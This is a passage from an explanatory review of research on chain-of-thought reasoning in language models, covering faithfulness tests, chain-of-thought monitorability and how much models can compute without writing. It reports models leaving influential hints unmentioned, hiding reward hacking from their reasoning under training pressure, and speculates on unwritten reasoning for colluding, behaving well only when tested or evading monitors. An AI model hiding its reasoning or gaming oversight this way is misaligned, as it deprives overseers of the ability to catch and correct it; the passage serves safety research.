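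The researchers then tested GPT-5.2 on the first three problems, with inputs of 5 to 101 items and 500 examples per size. With reasoning off, its accuracy fell to chance as the inputs grew. With reasoning on, it was nearly perfect at every setting, and its token count grew roughly linearly with input size. On tasks that a BAPO can do in one step, such as finding the largest number in a list, models were accurate without reasoning and did not use more tokens on longer inputs. This contrast is good evidence that reasoning length can vary with the amount of work a problem requires.

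To test the effect of having too little space to reason, the researchers switched off GPT-5.2's hidden reasoning and told it to solve each problem in exactly 50, 100 or 200 words. With 50 or 100 words, the model recovered only part of the lost accuracy. With 200 words, it was nearly perfect at 101 items on the number-pair and network problems. The test didn't work for counting bits because GPT-5.2 often refused to count step by step or jumped straight to a wrong total.

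The proofs give a rate of growth, not a number of tokens, so no one could have predicted from them that 200 words would be enough. A real model may also handle a short input in one pass, and a model that can run code could count the bits with a short program.

### Why chains run longer than the minimum

Even when a problem requires a minimum length of reasoning, a model can write much more than that. GPT-5.2 could solve the number-pair problem with 101 items in 200 words, while Gemini 2.5 Pro used 8,000 to 9,000 tokens. Theory and experiment both suggest that each model would need to write more if the list doubled in length, but most of the difference between the two models has nothing to do with the problem. *Decomposing Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the overhead from wordiness varied about ninefold between models.

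Some of the extra length comes from how developers reward models. Zhai and colleagues prove that if the reward depends only on a correct answer and ignores length, no finite average stopping point is optimal. Roughly speaking, another step might help and carries no penalty. This can't be the whole explanation, because where extra reasoning lowers accuracy, even a reward for correctness alone favours stopping. Zhai and colleagues propose subtracting a small penalty for each step. The developers of Kimi K3 similarly penalised attempts that overran a token budget. Such a penalty can shorten a chain without removing work the answer needs, but Tomlinson and colleagues point out that a fixed budget will eventually be too small for problems whose minimum chain length grows with the input.

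The effect of chain length on a given question depends on how often the model gets that question right. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) found that length made little difference on questions the model nearly always or almost never got right. On questions it sometimes solved, accuracy was highest when the chain was about as long as the average correct attempt, or slightly shorter, and dropped as chains got longer or shorter than that.

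Short chains can be more informative than long ones about a model's internal computation. A long chain may contain necessary work, checking or repetition, and the token count doesn't distinguish them. But if a model without tools repeatedly solves large examples of a problem in far fewer tokens than the theory requires, it must be doing more work inside each forward pass than the theory assumes.

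## Do the written steps match what the model computed?

A model's written reasoning is faithful to the extent that it reflects what produced the answer. Reasoning can be sound and convincing without being faithful. Suppose a model is given a chemistry question along with a remark that a professor favours option C. It writes two paragraphs of correct chemistry and chooses C. If it chooses B whenever the remark is missing, the remark determined the answer, but a reader couldn't tell that from the two paragraphs.

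Researchers test faithfulness mainly by adding a hint to the prompt and checking whether the model mentions it, by deleting or editing steps and checking whether the answer changes, and by examining the network's activations.

### Planted hints

In a hint test, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, first without help and then with a hint that points to a particular option. They keep only the cases where the model switches to that option, and calculate how often its reasoning mentions the hint. If the model switches on 30 of 100 questions and its reasoning mentions the hint in 12 of those 30, it scores 40%.

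The best-known test of this kind, Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), used six types of hint, including a user's suggested answer, a visual pattern marking one option, and an answer placed in the question's metadata. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had changed its answer 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Chains that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it. When reinforcement learning made models rely on hints more often to earn rewards, they still mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

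Young gave the same six types of hint to 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style test, and GPQA Diamond, a science test. Of the 10,276 answers the hints influenced, the share that mentioned the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Training method and model family predicted this share better than model size did.

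The rate also varied with the type of hint. Across the 12 models, it was 53.9% when a user suggested an answer and 35.5% when the hint appealed to consistency. Young also cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Perhaps the model mentions harmful hints more often because they conflict with the rest of its reasoning and helpful ones don't.

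Scores depend on the method used to decide whether a chain mentions the hint. Young applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases, and the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. Comparing Young's figures with Anthropic's is therefore risky, but the 50-point gap between models within Young's study is probably too large for the scoring method to explain.

A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in the reasoning about 87.5% of the time, but in the final answers only 28.6% of the time. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress mention of it in their answers. A simpler explanation is that answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning anyway. Either way, customers who can't read the full reasoning would probably miss many of the acknowledgements.

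*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a hint might lead the model to look for an argument for option C, and the argument it writes down might then produce the answer, even though the text is incomplete. This is a fair objection to treating hint scores as a general measure of faithfulness, but the text would still not tell a reader that the hint was there.

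### Deleting steps

If a model gives the same answer however its written reasoning is changed, the reasoning probably wasn't producing the answer. Young describes an early test by Lanham and colleagues (2023), who cut chains of thought short, paraphrased them and inserted mistakes. The effect on Claude models' answers varied substantially from task to task.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Time-for-Accuracy*, turn the idea into a score called Effective Logical Depth (ELD). They count a "break" at step t if the model answers correctly with the full chain but incorrectly without that step. The average number of breaks over many problems is the step's flip rate, ρ(t), and the score adds up the flip rates of all T steps:

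ELD = c × [ρ(1) + ρ(2) + … + ρ(T)],

where c is a scaling constant, taken here as 1. Five steps with flip rates of 0.6, 0.5, 0.1, 0 and 0 would have an ELD of 1.2, although a reader would count five steps. The name comes from Charles Bennett's "logical depth", which is roughly the time that a near-shortest program needs to derive a result. Nobody can compute logical depth in general, so ELD uses the model's behaviour as a stand-in.

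Wang and colleagues first checked that their test problems needed written steps. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to add up lists of whole numbers between −9 and 9, either answering immediately or writing a running total after each number. In a third condition, they gave the model the first four running totals from one of its own correct solutions and required an immediate answer.

| Numbers in the list | Correct with no steps | Correct with first four steps only | Correct with all steps |
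|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 34.4% | – | 100% |
| 8 | 8.2% | 17.5% | 85.8% |
| 16 | 3.8% | 1.3% | 75.0% |
| 32 | 1.2% | 0.0% | 57.6% |

For the longer lists, the first four totals did not help without the rest. This is good evidence that the model used its written steps to compute the answer, at least for a small model on a task made up of successive additions.

In the next experiment, the researchers cut correct chains at different points and let the model continue. With 32 numbers, Llama went wrong 53.2% of the time when the cut came in the first 15% of the chain, and 12.4% of the time when it came in the last 30%. The error rate averaged 22.5% over all cuts, which would give the 32-step chains an ELD of about 7.

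Wang and colleagues conclude that long computations depend most on their early steps. But their experiment removed the chosen step and everything after it, whereas ELD is defined by removing only one step. An early cut therefore left the model with far more additions to redo, and it may have failed more often only because longer sums give more chances for error. With lists of eight numbers, Llama instead failed more often after late cuts.

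The score also depends on what the model has to do with the remaining text. In a third experiment, the researchers took human-written solutions to grade-school mathematics problems and deleted the first three steps. When the model saw only the rest of the solution, without the question, it still gave the correct answer at least 97.6% of the time. When it also saw the question and had to solve the problem again, accuracy fell to 76.5% for one style of solution and 79.8% for another. The first result is high partly because the researchers excluded cases where the model's answer did not appear in the remaining steps. Still, the contrast shows that a model can use the same solution in two ways, by continuing the calculation or by looking up the answer.

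A chain can have a low ELD and still be useful. If a model writes an important result twice, deleting either copy alone may change nothing, even though the model needs one of them.

In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) added text instead of deleting it. They sampled continuations from longer and longer portions of a chain and looked for passages that changed the probability of the chain's own final answer by more than 10 percentage points. Only 41.9% of gpt-oss-120b's chains on GPQA Diamond contained such a passage, as did 15% of the smaller gpt-oss-20b's chains on questions of ethical judgement. This fits the earlier finding that reasoning models can often give their final answer after the first step. However, the method can miss reasoning whose influence builds up gradually over many sentences.

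### Reading the activations

Deletion tests show whether the answer depends on the text, but not what the network did with it. Interpretability researchers try to find that out by studying the network's activations. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. They used an attribution graph, a diagram of which internal features influenced which others on the way to the output.

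One set of features in the network estimated the size of the sum while another, in parallel, computed its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together these gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the method taught in schools of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens.

The model had presumably learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, and learned to do addition separately. The case shows that a model can describe its own method wrongly even when its answer is right and the method it describes would work. However, the model gave this description after doing the sum without writing any steps. The result doesn't carry over directly to a chain of thought, which comes before the answer and can help produce it.

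*AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights July 25* reports that attribution graphs work on several models but explain only a minority of prompts. The roundup also describes "persona vectors", activation patterns that researchers derive from a plain-language description of a personality trait and use to detect when a model expresses it. Tools like this can detect a property without reconstructing the whole calculation.

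A probe is a simpler tool of the same kind. It is a small classifier that learns to predict some property from the activations. Anwar and colleagues compared a probe with two language models that read the reasoning text. All three predicted, from part of a chain of thought, whether a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model would eventually give a safe response to a harmful request. On three sets of requests, the probe's balanced accuracy was 68.5% to 74.1%, where guessing scores 50%. The better of the two language models scored 63.8% to 68.1%.

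The activations therefore seem to contain some information that the text readers could not get from the words. The comparison is not quite even, because a probe learns from labelled examples of the exact property it predicts.

### Reasoning text as stored state

Levy and colleagues argue that people are wrong to expect reasoning text to be an explanation. They compare a model to a person with a whiteboard and no memory. In their view, the text is stored state that holds what the next forward pass needs to continue, just as a program stores intermediate values.

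Their main example is the Catalan numbers, a sequence that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. A program can calculate each number from the ones before it:

42 = (1 × 14) + (1 × 5) + (2 × 2) + (5 × 1) + (14 × 1).

Suppose the program writes down each number and rereads the whole list before calculating the next. It needs the list 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 to calculate 42, but the list does not show the multiplications and additions it used. A program using a different formula could write the same list.

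A program could also calculate two numbers at a time and write down only the second, leaving half the results out of the list. Or it could add 10 to every number before writing it and subtract 10 after reading it. The list would then begin 11, 11, 12, 15, and anyone who took the numbers literally would misunderstand it, although the program would still reach the correct answer. Levy and colleagues suggest that a phrase such as "I need to reconsider this approach" might similarly have a different meaning for the model than it has in English.

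The argument shows that reasoning text can be useful to a model without explaining its answer, but not how often this happens. Levy and colleagues go beyond the evidence when they state as a general fact that reasoning tokens are not a faithful explanation. In Young's study, the best model mentioned about nine in ten of the hints that influenced it, though mentioning a hint is far from a full account of the computation. Models also learn to write from human text, so a private code could develop only if training pushed them away from the ordinary meanings of words.

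Stored state can also be informative. A reader of the ordinary Catalan list learns that the program reached 14 before 42, and can check whether 14 is correct.

### How training changes what models write

Most of the evidence about training concerns reward hacking, where a model earns a high score in a way its developers did not intend. For example, a coding model might write a program that passes the tests without doing the task. Developers would like the model's reasoning to reveal this.

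Training that puts pressure on a model's reasoning can make that reasoning less revealing. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, which describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which the training process had access to the model's thoughts. Signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, while words related to hacking became 61% less common in the text. The share of reward hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

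If the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, unmentioned hacks became about four times as common. Google also examined a comparable run in which the training process no longer had access to the thoughts, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This makes it more likely that pressure on the thoughts caused the change, although the evidence comes from one small run. Nearly two-thirds of the hacks still appeared in the reasoning at the end.

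*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports that rewarding a model for safe-looking answers can also make its reasoning look safe, even when the reasoning is hidden from the training process. Learning to write safe-looking answers may lead the model to write safe-looking reasoning too. Safe-looking reasoning may also make a safe-looking answer more likely, in which case the reward reinforces both. The paper proposes a remedy for each effect, and together the remedies improved both monitoring and task performance compared with ordinary training.

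By contrast, *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers can make reasoning easier to monitor even when nobody intends it to. The gains were smaller when training allowed longer contexts, and negligible when the training tasks were too hard. *Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought* describes the earlier research as inconsistent and proposes a framework for predicting when training will make reasoning harder to monitor.

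Developers can also directly train models to state in their reasoning when they are exploiting a flaw in the reward. *AI Safety at the Frontier* describes a method that does this and reduced undetected exploitation from 88% to 6%.

Anwar and colleagues wanted a method that would work without examples of the behaviour to be detected. They reward a chain of thought for how much it reveals about the output that follows. For each prompt, the model produces several pairs of a chain and an output. The method then calculates how probable each output is after its own chain, and compares this with its average probability after all the chains for that prompt. The reward is

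r = (1 / output length) × log(probability after its own chain / average probability after all chains).

Suppose there are four chains and a one-token output has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after the others. The average is 0.3, so the reward is log(0.8/0.3), or about 0.98. If the output were equally likely after every chain, the reward would be zero, because reading the chain would not help predict the output.

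A model could earn this reward by developing a private code between its chains and its outputs. To discourage this, Anwar and colleagues penalise the model when a given chain starts leading to different outputs than it did before. The training also focuses on the least informative chains, so that the average can't rise just because already informative chains improve.

They first tested the method on a version of gpt-oss-120b that they had trained to write shorter reasoning. Another language model scored the reasoning from 0 to 4 for how complete and readable it was. Shortening had lowered the average score on GPQA Diamond from 3.79 to 3.48. The method recovered 56% of this loss and kept 80% of the reduction in tokens. On AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, it recovered only 24% of the loss. The method also made misbehaviour easier to detect in models that had learned to conceal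 it.

The researchers then applied the method to the 7-billion-parameter model from the probe experiment, which nobody had deliberately made harder to monitor. Predictions of whether its response would be safe improved for both text readers and for the probe:

| Set of requests | GPT-4.1 nano reading the text | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B reading the text | Probe reading the activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 60.5% → 70.2% | 63.8% → 74.6% | 71.4% → 80.2% |
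| StrongREJECT | 64.1% → 67.4% | 68.1% → 73.4% | 74.1% → 77.1% |
| SORRY-Bench | 61.3% → 66.1% | 64.5% → 69.8% | 68.5% → 73.6% |

These gains show that training can make reasoning more useful for prediction, which differs from making it more faithful. A model can become more predictable because its reasoning reveals more about what it was already going to do, or because its behaviour changes to something the reasoning describes better. The behaviour did change here, since unsafe responses on HarmBench fell from 25.7% to 19.0%.

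There is less evidence that the answers came to depend more on the text. At the stronger training setting, the share of gpt-oss-120b's chains with at least one influential passage rose from 41.9% to 45.5%, a difference well within the margin of error. The average chain grew from 71 to 115 sentences. Anwar and colleagues tested fairly small or deliberately altered models and did not establish whether the gains would persist after further training.

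### Unfaithful reasoning can still be informative

An overseer rarely needs a complete account of a model's computation. Someone supervising a coding agent may only want to know whether it is about to delete a database, and the agent's reasoning could mention the deletion even if it omits most of the computation. Researchers call the usefulness of reasoning for such checks monitorability, which is a weaker property than completeness. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) uses the term for how well people can identify particular aspects of a model's actions, such as whether they will cause harm.

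Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argued on this basis for monitoring models' reasoning in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations. They accepted that some misbehaviour would go unnoticed, and recommended monitoring alongside other safety methods. They also warned that monitorability might be fragile and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it.

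Experiments by Guan, Wang and colleagues support this position. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, they found that monitors that read the reasoning outperformed monitors that saw only the model's actions, and that longer chains were usually easier to monitor. The second result need not conflict with Anthropic's finding that chains omitting a hint were longer than chains mentioning it, because Guan, Wang and colleagues studied what happens as models do more reasoning, while Anthropic compared chains by whether they mentioned the hint.

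Reasoning text should be most informative when the model can't do the task without it. Using a hint in a multiple-choice question takes little computation, so a model can do it without writing anything down. Hint tests may therefore understate how informative reasoning text is on harder tasks. Llama could hardly ever add 32 numbers without writing the running totals, and anyone reading those totals could follow the sum. *AI Safety at the Frontier* likewise reports that monitoring remains effective when a task requires multi-step reasoning.

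Models differ in which tasks they need written steps for. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* reports that monitoring the chain of thought is substantially less effective for GPT-6 Astra than for OpenAI's earlier Sol model, and that Astra can do much more than Sol without writing any reasoning.

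## How much can a model work out without writing anything down?

Llama-3.1-8B could almost never add 32 numbers correctly without writing running totals, but newer and larger models can work out a good deal when they answer immediately. The problems a model can solve this way make up its no-CoT (no chain-of-thought) capability. Researchers measure it mainly because an overseer can't read reasoning that the model never wrote.

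To measure how much a model can work out internally, researchers have to stop it from reasoning in writing, then find a scale for the difficulty of the problems it still solves. They usually use the time a skilled person would need to solve them.

### Forcing an immediate answer

Some models let the user switch reasoning off. Gemini 3 Pro doesn't, so in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt wrote the opening of the reply and left the model to fill in the answer. The prompt also included 20 example questions with immediate answers, which made the model much less likely to reason. Greenblatt marked a response wrong if it included any reasoning.

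This procedure could underestimate what the model can do without written reasoning, because it marks the model wrong on questions it might have answered correctly at once, and because the unusual prompt may lower its performance. It could also overestimate this ability, because Greenblatt used the model through an intermediary, OpenRouter, and there is a small chance that the model sometimes produced reasoning that OpenRouter did not pass on.

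*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* used low reasoning effort and an instruction meant to make the model answer as if from memory. It reports no hidden reasoning tokens in any of the 71,000 samples from one experiment, which is reassuring, although the token counts come from OpenAI.

Results are easier to interpret when the answer is a single token, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option, because the model has no room for written working. When the answer is a computer program, each token can build on the ones before it, so the answer itself partly serves as a chain of thought.

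### Turning solved problems into minutes

Kwa and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measured models by their 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. To find it, researchers fit a curve to the model's success rate on tasks of different lengths:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵏ),

where t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon, and k sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives one half.

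Suppose a model gives immediate answers to 100 problems at each of four lengths:

| Time a person needs | 1 minute | 2 minutes | 6 minutes | 12 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved out of 100 | 75 | 60 | 33 | 20 |

A curve with h = 3 minutes and k = 1 fits these results, so the model's 50% horizon is three minutes, even though none of the problems took a person exactly that long. The curve gives a success rate of 1 / (1 + 2), or 33%, at 6 minutes and 80% at 45 seconds. All these times are how long a person takes to solve a problem, while the model itself answers almost immediately.

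The method works only if the success rate falls clearly as the problems get longer. If the model solved nearly all the problems at every length, the curve would be almost flat, and any estimate of where it crossed 50% would be a guess about untested problems.

### About three minutes for GPT-5.5

*Think Fast* (2026), a joint project of Redwood Research and other AI safety groups, applied this method to 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), using 43 benchmarks. The benchmarks covered mathematics, coding, general knowledge, tool use and safety-relevant skills such as hiding messages in text. Ward, Gould and Woodruff summarise the results in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

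Human time here means the average time a person takes with a calculator, pencil and paper but no language model. The researchers had recorded times for some benchmarks and ran small trials for others. For the rest, they showed Claude Opus 4.7 examples of real human times and asked it for estimates.

GPT-5.5 had a 50% horizon of about three minutes, with a 95% confidence interval of 50 seconds to 62 minutes. The interval is probably so wide because the result depends heavily on which benchmarks are in the suite. The researchers accounted for this by repeating the calculation 10,000 times with randomly resampled benchmarks, questions and attempts.

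Another measure of difficulty was the length of a reasoning model's chain of thought, in tokens. OpenAI's older model o3-mini attempted each question eight times, and the question's score was the length of the shortest chain of thought among its correct attempts. By this measure, GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about 1,500 tokens, meaning that it could immediately answer about half of the questions for which o3-mini wrote that much. Some of o3-mini's text was probably unnecessary, so these questions may have required much less than 1,500 tokens' worth of work.

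The time horizon doubled about every 373 days, with a 95% interval of 167 to 691 days. The trend stayed roughly the same when Ward and colleagues dropped any single model or used only questions with measured human times. Kwa and colleagues had found a doubling time of 182 days for software tasks where models could reason in writing. The two trends diverged after GPT-4, and Ward and colleagues conclude that most of the progress since then has come from written reasoning.

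For mathematics alone, the estimates are similar. Greenblatt, in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, found a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and a doubling time of nine months. In that study, a model estimated how long all the problems would take humans.

Ward and colleagues call their figures a lower bound on how much hidden reasoning a model could do. Reasoning models rarely have to answer in one word, so they may do worse than they could with better prompts or more practice. A model might also learn to hide reasoning in innocent-looking text, which a test that allows no text before the answer can't measure. The three minutes is therefore a low estimate of what GPT-5.5 could do on tasks like these, but the confidence interval still applies, and a different set of tasks could give a lower figure.

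### GPT-6 Astra

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation that tests frontier models before their release, published Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* in December 2026. The report found that many of the properties that let overseers catch a misbehaving model were weakening, some faster than expected. A model's ability to solve problems without writing out its reasoning (its no-CoT capability) matters here because developers typically have one AI agent watch another by reviewing its actions and its reasoning text (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

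AISI used mathematics problems to measure how much models could do without written working. As the Chinese technology news service 凤凰网科技 reported in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best model AISI had tested before it only solved problems estimated to take about six minutes. If that time doubled every 373 days, it would take almost three years to rise from six minutes to 40.

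Researchers also ran Astra on 37 of the *Think Fast* benchmarks, where the horizon estimate was much less certain. On the 31 benchmarks with single-token answers, the usual fit gave a horizon of 2.5 hours, with a 95% interval from 13 minutes to far beyond the longest tasks in the suite. The fitted value of k was only 0.28, so the curve was nearly flat. In the worked example above, success fell from 80% to 50% as the tasks grew from 45 seconds to three minutes. For Astra, success fell by the same amount as the tasks grew from one minute to 2.5 hours.

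The curve was so flat largely because Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, compared with four for GPT-5.5. Scores that high give little information about where a model starts to fail. When the researchers removed the benchmarks on which Astra's performance hardly varied between questions, the horizon fell to 9.2 minutes. That is probably too low, because the removed benchmarks were the ones Astra did best on. They also added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks of two to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. This gave a horizon of about 19 minutes, with an interval of eight minutes to an hour. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a best guess of 15 to 40 minutes and compares it with an AISI estimate of 30 minutes for mathematics alone.

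That estimate depends heavily on the imaginary benchmarks. With three of them, at four, eight and 16 hours, the median horizon is 43 minutes. With 20, starting at one hour, it is 13 minutes. One commenter on the post objected that Astra might well succeed on more than half of real tasks lasting two to four hours. The commenter suggested that Astra has no well-defined horizon, but would probably be "somewhere north of 8 minutes". This seems the safer reading, and it still puts Astra ahead of the *Think Fast* trend, which predicted a horizon of about seven minutes by 2028.

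Comparing scores on individual benchmarks avoids the problem of fitting a curve:

| Task, answered without written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract grid puzzles) | 1% | 55% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Following a chain of lookups | 63% | 100% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 64% | 89% |
| KenKen (arithmetic puzzles on a grid) | 3% | 15% |
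| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| Writing shell commands | 88% | 87% |

Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks and scored 19.5 percentage points higher on average. Many of the largest gains were on tasks that seem to need several steps in sequence, but the gains on Sudoku and KenKen were small. OpenAI links better reasoning without a written chain of thought to lower perplexity (more accurate prediction of text) and to some changes in architecture.

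### Chaining facts instead of remembering answers

A model that answers a hard question immediately may have worked out the answer or remembered it. Competition problems often appear online with their solutions, and Ward and colleagues acknowledge that some of their benchmarks test factual recall. Questions that link unrelated facts are a better test of reasoning, since the model has probably never seen the answer next to the question.

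One of Greenblatt's questions asks for the birth year of the person who won the Oscar for best actor for a film released in the year 1900 plus the age at which Michael Faraday died. Faraday died at 75, Jack Nicholson won for a film released in 1975, and Nicholson was born in 1937. Researchers call each lookup a hop. In the notation of *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026), each hop is a function r that takes one item to the next, so the answer is

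1937 = r₃(r₂(r₁(Faraday))).

The items in between, here 75 and Nicholson, are called bridge entities. Gemini 3 Pro answered this question correctly without writing either one down.

Even when a question links two facts, a model may be able to answer it without combining them. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model might answer "United States" because the actress and the country often appear together in its training text, or because the United States is a common answer. Yang, Kassner and colleagues therefore excluded questions whose first and last items might have appeared together in training.

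Greenblatt took similar precautions. The questions linked unrelated subjects, and a model that always gave the most common answer would score below 5%. Greenblatt also avoided phrases such as "the 17th US president" because a model may treat that phrase as another name for Andrew Johnson. A question that appears to need two hops would then need only one.

On this set, Gemini 3 Pro answered 46% of two-hop questions and 18% of three-hop questions correctly. These figures rose to 60% and 34% when the prompt also contained the numbers from 1 to 300. The much older GPT-4 scored 9.7% and 3.9%. All the models Greenblatt tested scored at or near chance on four-hop questions.

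Models seem to be limited more by having to do steps in sequence than by the number of facts involved. In January 2023, the researcher Leo Gao predicted that language models would continue to struggle to combine facts without a chain of thought. One of his test questions asked for the atomic number of uranium plus the age at which the mathematician Euler died (92 + 76 = 168). Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro answered it correctly in all 128 attempts each. A model can look up those two numbers in parallel and then add them.

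Gao's harder question was to name the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube (76 + 6 = 82, which is lead). This needs one more lookup after the addition, and Opus 4.5 got it wrong every time. On larger sets of similar questions, Opus 4.5 scored 85.7% when the answer was the sum and 7.3% when it had to name the element with that atomic number.

A model can follow a chain more easily when the prompt contains the facts. When the prompt included a table of possible answers for each hop and repeated the tables and question, Opus 4.5 answered every two- and three-hop question correctly and over 75% of four-hop questions. GPT-6 Astra made no mistakes on the *Think Fast* suite's lookup task, which has chains of up to ten hops. That is a large advance in sequential work, but it doesn't show that Astra could link ten obscure facts from memory.

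Researchers have also tried to rule out memorisation by teaching models invented facts. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o failed to combine two invented facts, but could combine an invented fact with one they had already learned. The successes are strong evidence of unwritten reasoning, since no training text could have contained the combined answer. The failures suggest a model must learn a fact very well before it can use it in this way. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) similarly found that models can learn to chain facts internally, but only with a lot of training data.

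*Layer-Order Inversion* points out that a correct answer doesn't show whether the model went through the hops one at a time or had stored the combined relation. The network's activations can help settle this. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) converted the activations at each layer into predicted words and found that the reasoning progressed from layer to layer. It also found that models failed when the second hop involved facts outside the range of the two-hop training examples, even though the models knew each fact separately. One possible reason is that the second lookup has to happen in later layers, after the first, and those layers have different weights and may not have learned the fact.

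### What human minutes measure

Human time is a convenient scale, but two problems that both take a person three minutes can require very different amounts of sequential computation from a model. For example, a person might take about as long to look up five numbers and add them as to follow a chain of five lookups, each depending on the one before. Greenblatt found that models were better at the sum, although by a smaller margin than expected.

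Astra's estimated horizon varied widely between benchmarks. It was 15 seconds for KenKen, 1.5 minutes for Sudoku, 24 minutes for competition mathematics, and 2.6 hours for judging from an agent's actions alone whether it was sabotaging a task. The overall figure depends on the mix of tasks, so a developer worried about one kind of unwritten reasoning would learn more from the figure for that kind of task.

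Another difference is that AISI's figure is for a strong competition student, while Greenblatt's mathematics estimate is for the median participant in the AIME competition. A strong student would presumably solve the same problem faster, so the two sets of minutes aren't directly comparable.

### What a model could do with a few unwritten minutes

Ward and colleagues suggest that three minutes of human-equivalent reasoning might be enough for a model to make a single decision, such as whether to follow an instruction, whether a situation looks like a test, or which of several visible options to take. They think the model would probably need more for complex long-term planning, such as working out how to collude with other copies of itself or how to behave well in training only to protect its goals. Their trend would reach twenty-five minutes by 2030, which would allow much more.

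In the comments on the Astra estimate, one reader argued that even in four minutes a person has time to wonder about escaping and think of harmless-looking ways to investigate. Another replied that 15 to 60 minutes is still too short for real long-term planning or for evading good monitors, if AI companies are reasonably competent, which this second commenter doubted.

A 50% horizon probably overstates the length of plan a model could rely on, because succeeding half the time is a low standard when someone may catch the plan. Astra's 80% horizon is about one minute, or 1.5 minutes with the imaginary benchmarks included. It is also more useful than the 50% estimate because it depends much less on how Astra would do on untested tasks.

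The first reader also pointed out that a model can repeat its unwritten reasoning any number of times during a long task. But if an agent takes 50 actions and does three minutes' worth of unwritten reasoning before each, the total isn't equivalent to 150 minutes of continuous thought. A person with 150 minutes could build each thought on the one before. An ordinary transformer can return a result from its top layer to the bottom only as text, so the agent would have to leave its conclusions in its messages or actions, or work them out again each time. That could still be enough to follow a simple policy consistently, such as behaving well whenever a situation looks like a test.

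None of these experiments shows that current models actually hide their reasoning. Ward and colleagues measured how much a model could work out without writing it down, and they note that some models write out their reasoning even when they don't need to.

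## Can filler text carry hidden computation?

Gemini 3 Pro answered more two- and three-hop questions correctly when the prompt also contained the numbers from 1 to 300. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* used the same numbers for every question, so the numbers were filler tokens, meaning text that carries no information about the problem. They could still help because a model computes at every token it reads, whatever the token means.

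### What happens at a dot

Suppose a prompt contains the question "What is the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon?", followed by ten dots and the word "Answer:". The correct answer is 74 + 6 = 80. Each dot enters the network as the same list of numbers, apart from information about its position. In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier positions, including the words of the question. The activations at a dot in a middle layer may therefore represent tungsten, or even the number 74.

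When the model reaches "Answer:", attention can draw on the values stored in the key-value cache for both the question and the dots. The model also predicts a next token at each dot, but the software ignores these predictions because the prompt already contains the next token.

The filler has to come after the question. At each token, the model can use only that token and the ones before it, so it can't use dots at the start of the prompt to work on a question that comes later.

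### Extra width without extra depth

In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) used a puzzle called 3SUM that suits filler well. The model sees a list of numbers and has to decide whether any three of them have digits that add up to a multiple of 10 in every position. In one example, the numbers are A = 05, B = 75, C = 22 and D = 13. The answer is yes, because the first digits of B, C and D add up to 10, and so do their second digits.

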